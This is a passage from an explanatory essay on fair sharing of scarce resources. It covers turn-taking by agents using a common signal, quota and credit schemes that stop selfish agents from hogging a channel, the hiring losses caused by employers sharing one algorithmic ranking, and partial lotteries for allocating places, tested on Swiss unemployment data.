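Taking turns, unlike independent randomisation, requires all agents to see the same signal, remember what they learned for each value, and find out whether they collided. It also requires a fairly stable group. In one simulation, 32 agents shared one channel and used 160 signal values. When each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of restarting and forgetting what it had learned, or about one restart every 300 rounds across the group, the group did no better than with random choice. Misread signals did less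 harm, and performance dropped only when about 10% of readings were wrong.

Shares also become unequal when agents join late. Cigler and Faltings let three-quarters of the agents join one at a time after the others had settled. When newcomers tried to transmit at every signal value, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times as many successful transmissions as the first quarter. When newcomers limited their attempts to their fair share, the last quarter ended up with about a fifth as many as the first.

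Some practical evidence supports the method. Cigler and Faltings cite a test by Wang and colleagues on a real wireless network, which carried two to three times as much data with the method as with random access. The devices used the data packets already being transmitted as their signal.

Agents may also learn to take turns without a built-in rule. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) simulated a fishery with up to 64 learning agents, each trying to increase its own long-term reward. The agents could not see the fish stock or each other's actions. When they were shown a shared, repeating series of arbitrary numbers, they learned to harvest in turn, and their combined reward rose by 258% on average. The largest increase was 3,306%, so a few cases that started from a very low reward may account for much of that average.

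### Stopping an agent that never gives way

An agent that ignores the rule can take over a channel by transmitting every time until the others give up. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge this weakness and address it in *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (2014). They first show how wasteful the conflict can be. Suppose two selfish agents want one resource, and each gains 1 by using it alone and loses 1 in a collision. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each tries half the time. A try is then equally likely to succeed or collide, so the agents gain nothing on average, although one of them could have gained 1 in every round by using the resource alone.

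Letting the first successful agent keep the resource forever doesn't help when resources are scarce, because agents compete harder for the larger prize and their expected gain is still zero. Cigler and Faltings propose charging for each successful use, at a price that makes each agent want the resource for only one signal value. Agents that lose one contest can still win another turn, so they have less reason to compete. However, the scheme needs someone to set the price, and it assumes that each extra turn is worth less to an agent than the one before.

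Danassis and Faltings (2018), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, replace the price with a quota. With N agents and R resources, the signal has N/R values, rounded up, and each agent may use a resource for only one of them. A monitor, which could be a port authority, a wireless access point or a program at each charging station, logs successful uses. A wireless network, for example, could stop relaying data for an agent that exceeds its quota. Danassis and Faltings prove that agents can then gain very little by breaking the rule, provided the resources are all worth the same to every agent.

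The monitor only has to count successes, which is as easy as enforcing a cap, and never has to check whether an agent gave way at random. An agent that refuses to give way may win its turn sooner, but it still gets only one. The quota also makes the final shares equal without a long list of signal values, so ten agents sharing one resource need only ten values.

The monitor can enforce the quota with an internal currency. Suppose each agent starts with 100 credits and a turn costs 100. After a successful turn, the monitor refunds 99 credits, so the agent cannot afford a second turn in the same cycle. The price falls to 99 in the next cycle, and the agent can pay again. After a collision, the monitor refunds the full price. An agent could save until the price had halved and then buy two turns, but this would take about 69 cycles, and the monitor can issue a new currency before then.

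### When employers share one ranking

Scarce places such as jobs usually go to the people with the highest scores. If several employers use similar scoring systems, they choose and reject the same applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make hiring worse overall, even when the shared system is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

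In their main model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants with its own panel, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

A small example shows how the more accurate ranking can do worse. Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally ordinary.

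| Position of the excellent applicant | Each firm's panel | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 65% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants and miss the excellent one 15% of the time. If both use panels, the first firm misses the excellent applicant 40% of the time. The second firm then hires that person if its panel ranked them first (60%), or second behind the applicant the first firm just hired (half of 20%). So the second firm misses them 30% of the time, and both firms miss them in 12% of cases.

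Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| The firm uses | The other firm uses a panel | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 44% | 42.25% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and get 42.5% each, when they could have had 44%. Agents that skip a random delay have a similar incentive.

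Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list must be better on average than the second applicant on the same list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor is less accurate. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

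The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. It is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm examples, and in a three-firm example the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also depends on the type of ranking error. In one standard model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. In another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. A sufficiently accurate algorithm is better for everyone even when they share it. These results are all theoretical and don't use hiring records.

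### Awarding some places by lottery

Shared scores can also exclude the same people everywhere. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use one ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each employer holds its own lottery, about 42% get none (0.75³). The lotteries must be independent, because a single draw used by all three would exclude 75% again.

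In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for awarding at least some places by lottery. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, based for example on need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a draw ignores the other's claim. Broome argues that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have a chance, so he proposes lotteries in which stronger claims get better odds.

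Jain and colleagues add that scores are uncertain. Someone may score low only because the training data contained few similar people, and if many employers rely on the same score, that person can lose every opportunity because of one mistake. They mention a report that more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies buy automated hiring tools from the same supplier.

The main objection to a lottery is that it may pass over someone with a much stronger claim. Jain and colleagues, who take this objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, give the example of two patients who need a kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving if given it and the other with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, which seems very unfair to the first.

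They reply that the lottery should include only people near the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the top 125 would get places outright. The next 250 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 125 places, and the rest would get nothing. This protects the strongest claims but creates a new cut-off. The person ranked 376th would have no chance of a place, even though their score may be almost identical to that of the person ranked 375th, who would enter the lottery.

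To measure how much accuracy is lost with a partial lottery, Jain and colleagues used Swiss data from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help finding work. They used three kinds of model to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so that scarce training and job-search support could go to those people. About 44% of the whole group did stay unemployed that long. Among the quarter of people each model scored highest, the average was 63.3%. The partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, so about two more of every 250 places would go to people who would have left unemployment within a year anyway.

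Jain and colleagues also tried a lottery based on how much the predictions varied. They trained 11 versions of each model on different random halves of the training data. If all 11 versions placed a person in the top quarter, that person got support outright. Otherwise, the person's odds of getting support depended on how many versions placed them there.

| Type of model | Places awarded by lottery | Long-term unemployed among those selected, without lottery | With lottery |
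|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The loss was small partly because the scores were not very accurate. With better predictions, a lottery would pass over more people who really had stronger claims. Jain and colleagues also limit their argument to scarce goods that people compete for. They reject lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant's case must be judged separately.

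An employer that holds a lottery bears the loss in accuracy, while much of the benefit goes to applicants whom other employers have turned down. Employers may therefore prefer that others hold the lotteries. An outsider cannot tell from one round of hiring whether an employer held a lottery, but the employer could let outsiders check by publishing the odds and holding the draw in front of witnesses.
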